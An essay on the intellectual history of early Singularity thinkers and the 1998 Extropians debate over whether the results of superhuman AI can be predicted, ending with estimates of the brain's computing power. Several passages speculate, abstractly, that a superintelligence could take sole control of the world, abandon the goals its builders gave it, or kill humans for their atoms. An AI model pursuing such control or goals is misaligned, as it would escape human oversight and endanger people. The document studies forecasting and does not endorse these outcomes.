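# Early Singularity Thinkers on Whether the Outcome of AI Can Be Predicted

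## The people, the idea and what it means to predict (1965 to 1997)

The Singularity is the expected transition to a world shaped by greater-than-human intelligence. Some writers define it by the speed of the change, others by the arrival of superintelligence (a mind far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task), and others by the impossibility of knowing what comes after. From the late 1990s to about 2005, a small group of writers argued in essays and on mailing lists about whether anyone could predict what smarter-than-human machines would bring about, without reaching agreement. Most of them were transhumanists, people who think that humans can and should use technology to outgrow their biological limits, and many expected such machines within a few decades.

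They started from two older texts, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking in Britain. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, and creatures in human form had existed for only about a million of them. Getting from the lizard to a baby was mostly a matter of money, and a baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop "explosively", meaning far faster than ever before, and Good guessed this would happen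 in 1978. Good accepted that machines might hit a ceiling, and end up translating languages and writing poetry at great speed but without much inspiration, but thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

Good (1965) gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The argument is as follows, including one step that the philosopher David Chalmers later made explicit.

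1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any human can. If humans designed it, it can therefore design a better machine than itself.
4. Its successor is in the same position, and so is each machine after that.
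5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good attached a proviso that later quotations often drop: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The argument rests on several assumptions. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, pointed out that it requires intelligence to be comparable across very different systems. It also assumes that each machine will design a better one if it can, so Chalmers added the condition "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation, or people actively preventing the next step. The weakest assumption is probably about the size of the gains. Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs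 a better one, as Good required, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. An explosion needs gains that stay steady or grow from one generation to the next, and Good did not argue that they would. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the idea are scientifically implausible.

Good nevertheless thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and that human survival depended on building one early. He thought the first such machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and work in parallel on an enormous scale. He would not guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also expected society to change in an unimaginable way. So the oldest version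 of the argument already combines a forecast that ultraintelligent machines will be built with a refusal to describe what follows.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He made the refusal the centre of a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the text of the talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after.

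Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge was confident that at least one route would work because there were several. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a mind from nothing, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

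All of these routes except the biological one depend on better hardware, and Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computers. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that for the past thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." At the end of 2026, four years of that window remain.

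Vinge supports the claim about knowledge with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals, and they would create even more intelligent minds in even less time. As a result, Vinge reported, writers of "hard" science fiction, whose work is to extrapolate technology carefully, already felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer.

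In the original text, Vinge called the Singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The revised version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), has "our old models" instead. The extra word matters because, if only the old models fail, somebody might build new ones, and Vinge did try. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed would not reach a human insight even with a thousand years of experience. He thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from considering the strong kind, and he offered some: minds that communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech, and selves that people can copy and merge.

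Vinge made confident predictions about the approach to the Singularity. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until true technological unemployment arrived. The decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers involved. He argued that no government could stop it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. Vinge also described what people would see if the whole idea were wrong, perhaps because single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or because the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle were right in their arguments against machine minds. Nothing would ever "wake up", and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work.

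### The writers and where they argued

The most devoted readers of Vinge's essay were the Extropians. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute in California. "Extropy" was the members' word for a system's intelligence, order and capacity for growth, the opposite of entropy. The Observer (1995) described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into a Los Angeles apartment, but most of their discussion took place by email. The Extropians list dated from 1991, and More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, told prospective members that it "boils over with lively discussion". *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, opened with about 130,000 messages written by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects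 from cryonics to politics. Its maker then added the list's later incarnation, which brought the archive to 256,000 messages spanning 20 years.

Two regular participants applied their academic training to the question of prediction. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in physics and AI research, wanted people to bet on their forecasts. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at the London School of Economics, later wrote *Superintelligence*. Hanson (1998) set out to test Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and the 34 people invited to comment included Bostrom, More and Good.

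Eliezer Yudkowsky was on Hanson's list too. A self-taught writer, he had finished the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, at seventeen, and later made designing safe AI his life's work. In February 2000 he opened a separate list, SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale he had devised to rate how startling ideas about future technology are. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list; its moderators kept people on advanced subjects. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Yudkowsky's opponents on AI included Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training who was trying to build a general AI in his own companies,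 and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who wrote about what superintelligent machines should want.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and music synthesizers, reached a far larger public. He plotted long curves of technological progress and used them to predict when future advances would come. His website carried his own essays and reprinted other people's, including Vinge's under the title *What is the Singularity?* Universities took little part in the discussion. Good was an eminent academic, but as Chalmers noted, few people appreciated the 1965 paper when it came out, and later discussion took place mostly in internet forums, popular books and privately organised workshops.

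### Four questions and the form of an answer

These writers often addressed different questions, because "predicting AI" can mean predicting at least four things, namely when smarter-than-human intelligence will arrive, by what route, how fast it will then improve, and what the world will be like afterwards. An answer to one question does not settle the others. No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by Good's date, but his guess about artificial neural circuitry has held up well. Vinge gave a range for the date, several possible routes, and a speed (he wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event), and was pessimistic only about describing the aftermath.

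Each set of answers rests on a world model, which here means a person's picture of what causes what, from which forecasts follow. (AI researchers now also use the term for a component of an AI system.) In Vinge's world model, faster hardware makes superhuman minds possible, competition ensures that somebody creates them, and those minds then speed up progress, including progress on minds. Changing one link changes the forecasts. Chalmers, for instance, thought software was the bottleneck, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to when superhuman minds would arrive.

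A prediction can assign probabilities to several outcomes rather than describe a single future. Good's "more probable than not" and Vinge's "I'll be surprised if" both do this informally. Vinge puts most of the probability between 2005 and 2030 and leaves some for earlier, later and "never".

One advantage of probabilities is that evidence can change them by a definite amount. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) uses an example with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone who does not know which is which draws ball number 7 from the left urn. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 if the left urn is the small one and 1 in 1,000,000 if it is the large one. The ratio between those chances, called the likelihood ratio, is 100,000 to 1, which raises the probability that the left urn is the small one from 0.5 to about 0.99999.

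Forecasts about AI seldom meet such decisive evidence. Suppose Good had put the chance of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000 at 60 percent and a sceptic had put it at 10 percent. No machine appeared, an outcome to which Good would have given a 40 percent chance and the sceptic 90 percent, so the likelihood ratio is only 2.25 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. The missed date would count against the world model behind Good's forecast, but would not be enough to refute it.

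Many of the period's most interesting claims were conditional. Good, for example, argued that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion, and a person can be confident of this without knowing when such a machine will be built. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance that the machine will exist by some year, and an 80 percent chance that it would then set off an explosion, should multiply the two and give a 40 percent chance to both. Nobody can score a conditional forecast until its condition is met. The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which counted against Good's date but did not test his claim about an explosion.

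### Bostrom's case for trying

Bostrom wrote *Predictions from Philosophy?* in April 1997 and revised it twice by September 1998. It proposes "a philosophy whose aim is prediction". Bostrom argued that the big questions about technology involve so many sciences that specialists avoid them, leaving them to politicians and the popular press. He thought philosophers could do better if they learned enough science, because they had practice in clarifying concepts and were free to pursue whatever they liked. He put the chance of superintelligence within forty years at more than 50 percent, which made the work urgent.

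Bostrom said that "we can't know anything at all about these matters" is itself a philosophical thesis and needs an argument like any other. He was replying to those who would leave the subject to science-fiction writers.

Bostrom also tried to show that reasoning about superintelligence could make some progress. He imagined a superintelligence with complete knowledge of its own workings and complete power to change them, whose designers try to make it solve a physics problem by rewarding it with pleasure. He argued that it would rewire itself to feel the pleasure directly and lose all interest in physics. A stable machine of this kind therefore could not run on pleasure and pain alone; it would need goals that concern the outside world. Bostrom called the analysis naive and very preliminary, but it is a conditional prediction about a mind far beyond the human level, and he reached it by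 reasoning alone.

Bostrom made a more ambitious argument against the idea of a wall. As technology improves, the people or machines that control it get better at making the world match their desires. They also become able to change those desires, so the outcome ultimately depends on what they want to want. Long-range prediction would then depend mainly on the limits set by physics and the deepest desires of whoever holds the most power at the time. If influential agents share only a few such desires, history can end in only a few ways. His examples included a world arranged for maximal pleasure, one devoted to maximal reproduction, and one with nobody left in it. He called the paths toward such end states "tracks" and the claim that our future contains only one or a few of them the "track hypothesis".

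On this account, growing power makes the far future easier to predict in some respects. But this depends on deep desires being few, and Bostrom offered only fragments of an argument for that and did not endorse any particular list of them. Even someone who accepted the whole argument would know only that the probability is concentrated in a few outcomes, one of which is extinction, and not how likely each one is.

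Bostrom admitted that nobody could hope for near certainty on many of these questions. He thought they were still worth trying to answer because people would base very consequential decisions on guesses about the future, whether they acknowledged it or not, and might as well argue about the guesses first. He also praised Hanson's proposal for Idea Futures, a market in which people would bet on disputed scientific claims and future events. Its prices would give policy-makers a consensus estimate of the odds.

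## The 1998 exchange on whether the future can be known

In 1998 Hanson gave Bostrom and a dozen other writers the chance to question Vinge directly about prediction. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list in August that thirteen of the 34 people he had invited had written comments of up to 1,500 words each on Vinge's concept. The thirteen included Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, Hanson, the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, and the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen. Good and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec did not contribute. Vinge then answered the comments one by one, and from 6 to 19 September anyone on the list could join in. Hanson explained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. He hoped to avoid this by asking everyone about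 Vinge's version.

### What "unpredictable" would have to mean

In his comment, the Australian novelist Damien Broderick passed on three senses of "Singularity" that Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on transhumanism, had already distinguished. In the "Transcension", people change into something unknowable by augmenting themselves or uploading (copying a mind from a scanned brain and running it on a computer). The "Inflexion Point" is the moment when the S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off. The "Wall", or "Prediction Horizon", is the date after which people can no longer foresee or understand much of what happens. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous idea of the three, because too many discussions of it ended with someone declaring that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God.

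Bostrom divided Vinge's concept into three claims that could be true or false separately. Verticality is the claim that technological progress will become extremely fast, Superintelligence the claim that someone will create minds far beyond the human level, and Unpredictability the claim that people cannot know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom thought that whether the first two without the third would count as a Singularity was purely a question of definition, but that people had to settle it to avoid misunderstanding each other. In *Re: Black Goo*, a post to the Extropians list, Bostrom (1997) had pointed out that a Singularity defined by the failure of prediction exists only relative to an observer. If he found a way to make a meaningful forecast about the future of intelligence, no Singularity would occur for him, however fast computing power grew. He proposed calling that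 kind of limit "the horizon" instead.

In 1998 he also argued that anyone who accepted strict Unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. If people know little about the world after the Singularity and cannot find out more, nobody can tell which present actions lead to which results.

The argument does not prove Unpredictability false, because a consistent sceptic could accept the conclusion and stop trying. But very little knowledge is enough to avoid the conclusion. If people can learn that one way of building a superintelligence has a 51 percent chance of a good outcome and another has a 50 percent chance, they have a reason to choose the first. Vinge did not behave like a strict sceptic. In his reply to the comments, he wrote that if the transition turned out to be gradual, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death", which makes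 sense only if speculation can improve the odds.

### The track hypothesis

Bostrom offered two modest forecasts to show that some things about the future could be known. He expected a superintelligence to spread into space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected economic reasoning to predict some of the behaviour of independent agents if several competed after the Singularity.

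He then gave a more specific version of the track hypothesis, his idea that history can end in only a few ways. In the 1997 paper the ending depended on the deepest desires of whoever holds the most power. Now it depended on the values of the first superintelligence:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence what it values.
2. It will keep its most fundamental values. Bostrom thought that a tendency to rebel in favour of some worthier goal was at most a fact about human psychology.
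3. Its technology will let it arrange the world to suit those values.
4. The world will therefore move toward the state that contains the most of whatever the superintelligence values. Bostrom called such a state an attractor.
5. Influential people at the time will probably hold one of a fairly small number of values, so there are only a few likely attractors.

On this argument, anyone who wants to know what the world will look like after the Singularity should study the people likely to build the machine.

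Bostrom allowed that the builders might give the machine values they did not intend, but he treated this as a serious mistake and an exception. He found a superintelligence that wanted to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build one. If such mistakes are common, however, the builders' values are a poor guide to the outcome. Yudkowsky denied that the values would last. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), an essay that grew out of the exchange, he gave an 85 percent chance that beyond some level of intelligence a mind's logical goals are certain to displace the arbitrary ones its designers gave it. And a superintelligence can arrange the world to suit itself only if no equal opposes it. Bostrom suspected that none would, but he did not argue for this.

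Someone who gives each of the first three steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all three together only about 51 percent, and would still have to work out which values the builders will hold. Bostrom added that even someone who knew the dominant value was pleasure might be unable to compute which arrangement of matter produces the most of it, or to imagine how living in that world would feel. He granted that in this sense posthumans, the group's word for the beings that come after humans, might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he thought people could still usefully predict many aspects of posthumans' behaviour.

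### Limits from physics and mathematics

Nielsen set a lower standard for prediction, holding that people can predict something about the future whenever they have grounds for giving different outcomes different probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very probable. Nielsen therefore found it "ridiculous" to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

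Nielsen's own predictions concerned what such an AI could not do. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no AI will signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers discovered that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies unknown quantum states, and their proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can discover new limits on future technology without new physics or knowledge of what the technology will be. Mathematics also sets limits. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to find the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it, and computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can do this efficiently. Vinge recalled having once suggested, possibly through a fictional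 character, that after the Singularity people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure, but he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that are unattainable.

These limits are about as secure as any forecast can be, but they do not tell most people what they want to know. Knowing that signals cannot travel faster than light, for example, does not help anyone judge whether a superintelligence will leave humans alive. Nielsen admitted he was unsure how much anyone could say about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even in the existing world.

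Nielsen also thought it highly questionable that AI will take control of every area in which people care about being in charge, an assumption behind Vinge's wall that he called "Dominant AI". Humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, and the physicist Richard Feynman, despite his intelligence, never ran for president. Superintelligent machines might likewise want things that people are not using. Human life would then remain about as predictable as before in the areas the machines left alone.

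Yampolskiy's much later attempt to prove unpredictability, in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), is compatible with Nielsen's position. The argument is by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which is impossible by definition. But this conclusion applies only to precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and quotes Bostrom and Nielsen on what may be predictable. For example, people can expect a strong chess program to win without knowing its moves.

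### Goldfish, dogs and insects

Hanson attacked Vinge's goldfish comparison, which ranks minds on a single scale and assumes that no creature can understand anything well above it. He replied that theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas humans gained a general ability when they acquired language. People might need new concepts to understand posthumans, but Hanson saw no reason to think that they could not develop those concepts or learn them from someone else. Individual limits did not worry him much, because groups of people already manage systems that no single member understands. He thought the view of the future "fades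 into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall.

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, went further. Because a human with enough time and paper can carry out any computation, Sullivan compared the gap between a person and a superintelligence to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, rather than to the gap between a wristwatch and a computer. Sullivan thought that an open-minded person, given time and data, could understand anything a superintelligence did.

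Yudkowsky called this mathematically wrong. His counterexample was a process whose output no machine with fewer than 10<sup>18</sup> internal states could produce. Someone with unlimited paper could simulate it one step at a time, but a brain with about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses could not picture the whole process. A dog that had learned to push the right symbols around could likewise follow the steps without grasping the whole. He thought the process might not even need to be that large, since a sufficiently intelligent mind could write short programs with too many interacting properties for any human to grasp.

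This is a good answer to Sullivan, but it has little bearing on prediction. Engineers forecast the pressure in a gas tank without representing the motion of every molecule. Yudkowsky came close to conceding this when he said he might even bet that the behaviour humans could observe would "obey a few simple rules that anyone can understand", although humans would not be able to understand the thinking behind it.

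A different gap in Hanson's argument is that it doesn't account for how long understanding takes. A post to the list in July 1998, *Re: The Singularity*, compared humans to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. The old processor would eventually succeed, but the answer might be obsolete by then. People may be able to understand posthumans in principle and still be too slow to forecast what they do.

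Hal Finney, a programmer who posted during the open discussion, used insects to defend prediction. He wrote that insects probably do not understand anything, so it is unfair to ask whether they understand humans. He thought it better to ask whether the picture of the world built into their instincts works as well for humans as for everything else they deal with. Butterflies avoid large animals, and this instinct is right about people, since some try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans for a very long time. People might likewise predict the aspects of posthuman behaviour they can describe, without coming close to appreciating the thoughts behind it.

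Finney's examples are somewhat selective. Cockroaches are common because their instincts happen to work around people, and natural selection had many thousands of generations to adjust those instincts. Humans will not have that long to adjust to posthumans. A butterfly that flees from hands cannot anticipate a new pesticide or a builder who paves over its meadow, and such events determine whether its population survives. Humans could likewise be right about many small things concerning posthumans and still miss the one that matters most.

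Yudkowsky answered Finney the next day by reducing the motives of superintelligences to three questions, which he also worked through in *Singularity Analysis*. He asked whether they would still care about efficiency, and so might need the atoms in human bodies, whether they would value humans, and, if so, whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they need atoms and do not value humans, everyone dies. If they value humans but would not force an upgrade, people carry on, perhaps in a simulated world, until they choose to grow up. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of every question and said he did not have "the vaguest idea" of the answers. Although he was one of the firmest believers in an incomprehensible Singularity, he had listed some of its possible outcomes for humanity. Like Bostrom with his tracks, he had no way to assign them probabilities.

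### Vinge's reply

Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Creating superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and the progress that follows would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is much milder than saying that the future lies behind an opaque wall. He admitted having no "killer argument" against Hanson, and said that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view of superhumans increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of such a mind might be no deeper than a person's and sit on top of a vast unconscious organisation, so the result would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition. But Vinge's own intuition still favoured the strong claim of unknowability.

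Vinge also refused to replace "singularity" with "horizon". Mike Lorrey, another participant, had argued that people will become more intelligent and see further as they approach the Singularity, so it will always lie ahead of them. Vinge replied on 19 September that this assumes they remain the same people. A child in some sense contains the embryo it came from, but he thought "horizon" was a poor word for the change from one to the other. If minds could split, merge and change size, there might be no lasting "us" to approach the Singularity.

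In a post dated 15 September he sorted the possibilities into no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, AI rises from the human level to a vastly superhuman one within hours to months; in a soft takeoff this takes years or decades. He then ranked particular scenarios from most to least probable, remarking that betting on them was "really foolish now":

1. A very hard takeoff in a finely distributed system, one made up of many small connected parts.
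2. No Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage very complex software.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which people become superhuman with the help of machines.
4. "Metaman", a worldwide superorganism of people and machines, which would probably arrive gently. Vinge rated this level with amplification.

The two top-ranked scenarios are nearly opposites. By Nielsen's standard, Vinge was now making predictions, but only about the route and the speed, not about the world afterwards. The ranking is also hard to test because it has no numbers. Probabilities of 30, 28, 21 and 21 percent would fit it, and so would 90, 8, 1 and 1 percent.

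More usefully, Vinge described evidence that could distinguish the top two scenarios. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had never come by citing "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do, and attempts at very large systems would keep failing. If programming remained a deterministic branch of engineering, Vinge would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If engineers began to get results from powerful hardware by nondeterministic, biological methods, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Few others in the exchange named evidence that would favor one scenario over another.

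### Why the exchange broke up

The dispute over knowability was nearly settled before the open discussion got going. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that it was hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". The remaining question was speed. Hanson believed most thoughtful people would agree that superhuman AI might appear in the next billion years and that its world is difficult to envision now. But Vinge expected the AI within decades and the transformation within a few years of that, and Hanson wanted to see an analysis supporting this. He received an analogy with evolution in reply. Others took up the question, arguing over Moore's law and More's forecast of a "surge", but Vinge had little time to take part. According to Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion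 will be 9/6-19*, Vinge had warned that university duties might make him slow or brief.

By 11 September Hanson was complaining that many people expected "big fast change" but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. He said discussions broke up into lists of possibilities, and no single view received enough criticism to make progress. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test. He argued that somebody had to turn it into a specific model whose assumptions others could challenge, because a contest between analogies can't be resolved. He listed six factual topics to argue about, including the progress of computer hardware, the path of a self-improving AI and how human society would react.

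Hanson answered that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. He had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". An hour later Yudkowsky identified how they differed. Hanson was examining a concept in Vinge's mind, while Yudkowsky was asking about "Earth's Singularity", a real event that Vinge had noticed, not invented. On that view, Vinge's opinions had no special standing, and any sound model of the event could be used.

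Both complaints were fair, because a group cannot examine an idea that changes with each speaker, and nobody can refute one that has no detailed assumptions. Hanson's plan depended on Vinge having a detailed concept of his own, and Vinge didn't have one. After Vinge posted his two claims and his ranking, Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" on 16 September. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and was unwilling to defend his more dramatic opinions about when this would happen and how fast.

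Two days later Yudkowsky wrote up the exchange in the style of the King James Bible. In his account, Vinge, a mathematician, saw the Singularity as self-referential and therefore unknowable. Hanson, an economist, declared that it must proceed at a rapid but knowable pace "like all other revolutions". Nielsen, the quantum theorist, talked of probabilities, and Yudkowsky himself, who loved intelligence, exalted the Singularity above all other things. He wrote that many of them had an amateur's grasp of the others' subjects, but "each of them placed confidence in their own field above all others".

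The parody oversimplifies a little, since Hanson had also worked in AI and his answer to the goldfish came from the sciences of mind, not economics. But it helps explain why two weeks of argument changed so few minds. Participants who doubted Hanson's growth statistics or Yudkowsky's account of a self-improving program usually lacked the training to check them, and had little reason to give up a picture they understood better. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Thanks for Participating*, closed the discussion by hoping that it had helped "somewhat to clarify the state of the debate".

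### Porter's scenario matrix

In his original comment, the Australian transhumanist Mitchell Porter had proposed organising the disagreement by collecting all the scenarios, including those without a Singularity, and finding the assumptions that distinguish them. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes one axis of a table. Each cell is then a possible set of answers, and an empty cell is a scenario nobody has worked out yet. Porter also wanted "transhumanist world models", which would treat uploading, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and rising intelligence alongside population, the economy and the environment. He thought people could even model the growth of intelligence by assuming some relationship between the difficulty of each improvement and the resources of the mind attempting it.

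Two of the assumptions in dispute in 1998, for example, concerned whether the first superintelligence's original goals would last and whether it would take control alone or have to compete.

| | The original goals last | The goals change |
|---|---|---|
| **One superintelligence takes control** | The builders' values fix the end state, as in Bostrom's tracks. | The end state depends on goals that nobody chose, and forecasters have little to go on except physical limits. |
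| **Several compete** | Economic reasoning predicts much of how they deal with each other, and the result mixes several sets of values. | Goals that help their holders to spread become common, so evolutionary reasoning predicts the trend. |

Suppose a forecaster gives the original goals a 60 percent chance of lasting, whatever else happens. The chance that one superintelligence takes control probably depends on a third assumption, the speed of the takeoff, because a soft takeoff gives rivals time to catch up. Suppose the forecaster puts that chance at 80 percent after a hard takeoff and 20 percent after a soft one, and considers the two takeoffs equally likely. The overall chance of a single winner is then 50 percent, and the top left cell gets 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent. A second forecaster makes the same estimates, except that they put the chance of a hard takeoff at 80 percent. The chance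 of a single winner rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, and the top left cell gets about 41 percent. The forecasters can now see that their whole disagreement about the far future comes from one assumption about takeoff speed, and they can look for evidence on that.

Someone still has to supply the probabilities, and Porter himself added the programmer's warning "Garbage In, Garbage Out". The table also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 cells. Vinge observed that scenario planners often do better with three or four scenarios, but he found the "spreadsheet" approach attractive for the Singularity. As a novelist, he expected almost every cell to have stories in it. As the discussion closed, Porter listed possibilities that would have made reasonable axes for such a table, and announced that he had discovered what would actually happen by flipping a coin.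 According to his results, for instance, a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans and would not expand in all directions at just below the speed of light.

### Predictability as a matter of degree

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) no longer treats the future as either knowable or unknowable. He describes predictability as a matter of degree, which varies from one aspect of the future to another. The future is partly predictable if we can rule out even one scenario, or if we have a basis for assigning different probabilities to different futures (Nielsen's standard) or even for criticising one set of probabilities as less reasonable than another.

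Events further in the future are also not always harder to predict. It may be impossible to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but predictable that she will have reached her destination after five. Bostrom suggests that technology may be similar. He conjectures that if research and development never effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A forecaster who accepts this can predict many of those capabilities without knowing who will develop them or in what order. It is much harder to predict how people will use them, which Bostrom thinks may depend on the order in which they arrive.

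## Extrapolating from trends to dates (1996 to 2005)

Vinge never gave Hanson an analysis of why superhuman AI should arrive within decades. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil did publish calculations. Both estimated how much computing the human brain does. They then extrapolated, or continued a measured trend beyond the data, to find the year when a machine that powerful would become cheap.

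### From the brain to a date

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because researchers understood what it does and had written robot vision programs that do something similar. The calculation has five steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
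3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS.
4. Humanlike machines will make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, say when the "brain" costs $1,000.
5. If computers keep improving at the present rate, $1,000 will buy that much computing in the 2020s.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why the two played about equally well. But he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so an estimate ten times higher or lower would have passed the same check.

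Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, instead counted the brain's parts, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg counted the signals passing between groups of about 100 neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) gave one figure for reproducing what each region of the brain does and a much higher one for simulating every neuron in detail.

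| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Scale up a vision program by brain volume | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Count signals between groups of neurons | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Multiply neurons, connections and signals | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Reproduce the function of each region | 10<sup>16</sup> |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Simulate every neuron and connection | 10<sup>19</sup> |

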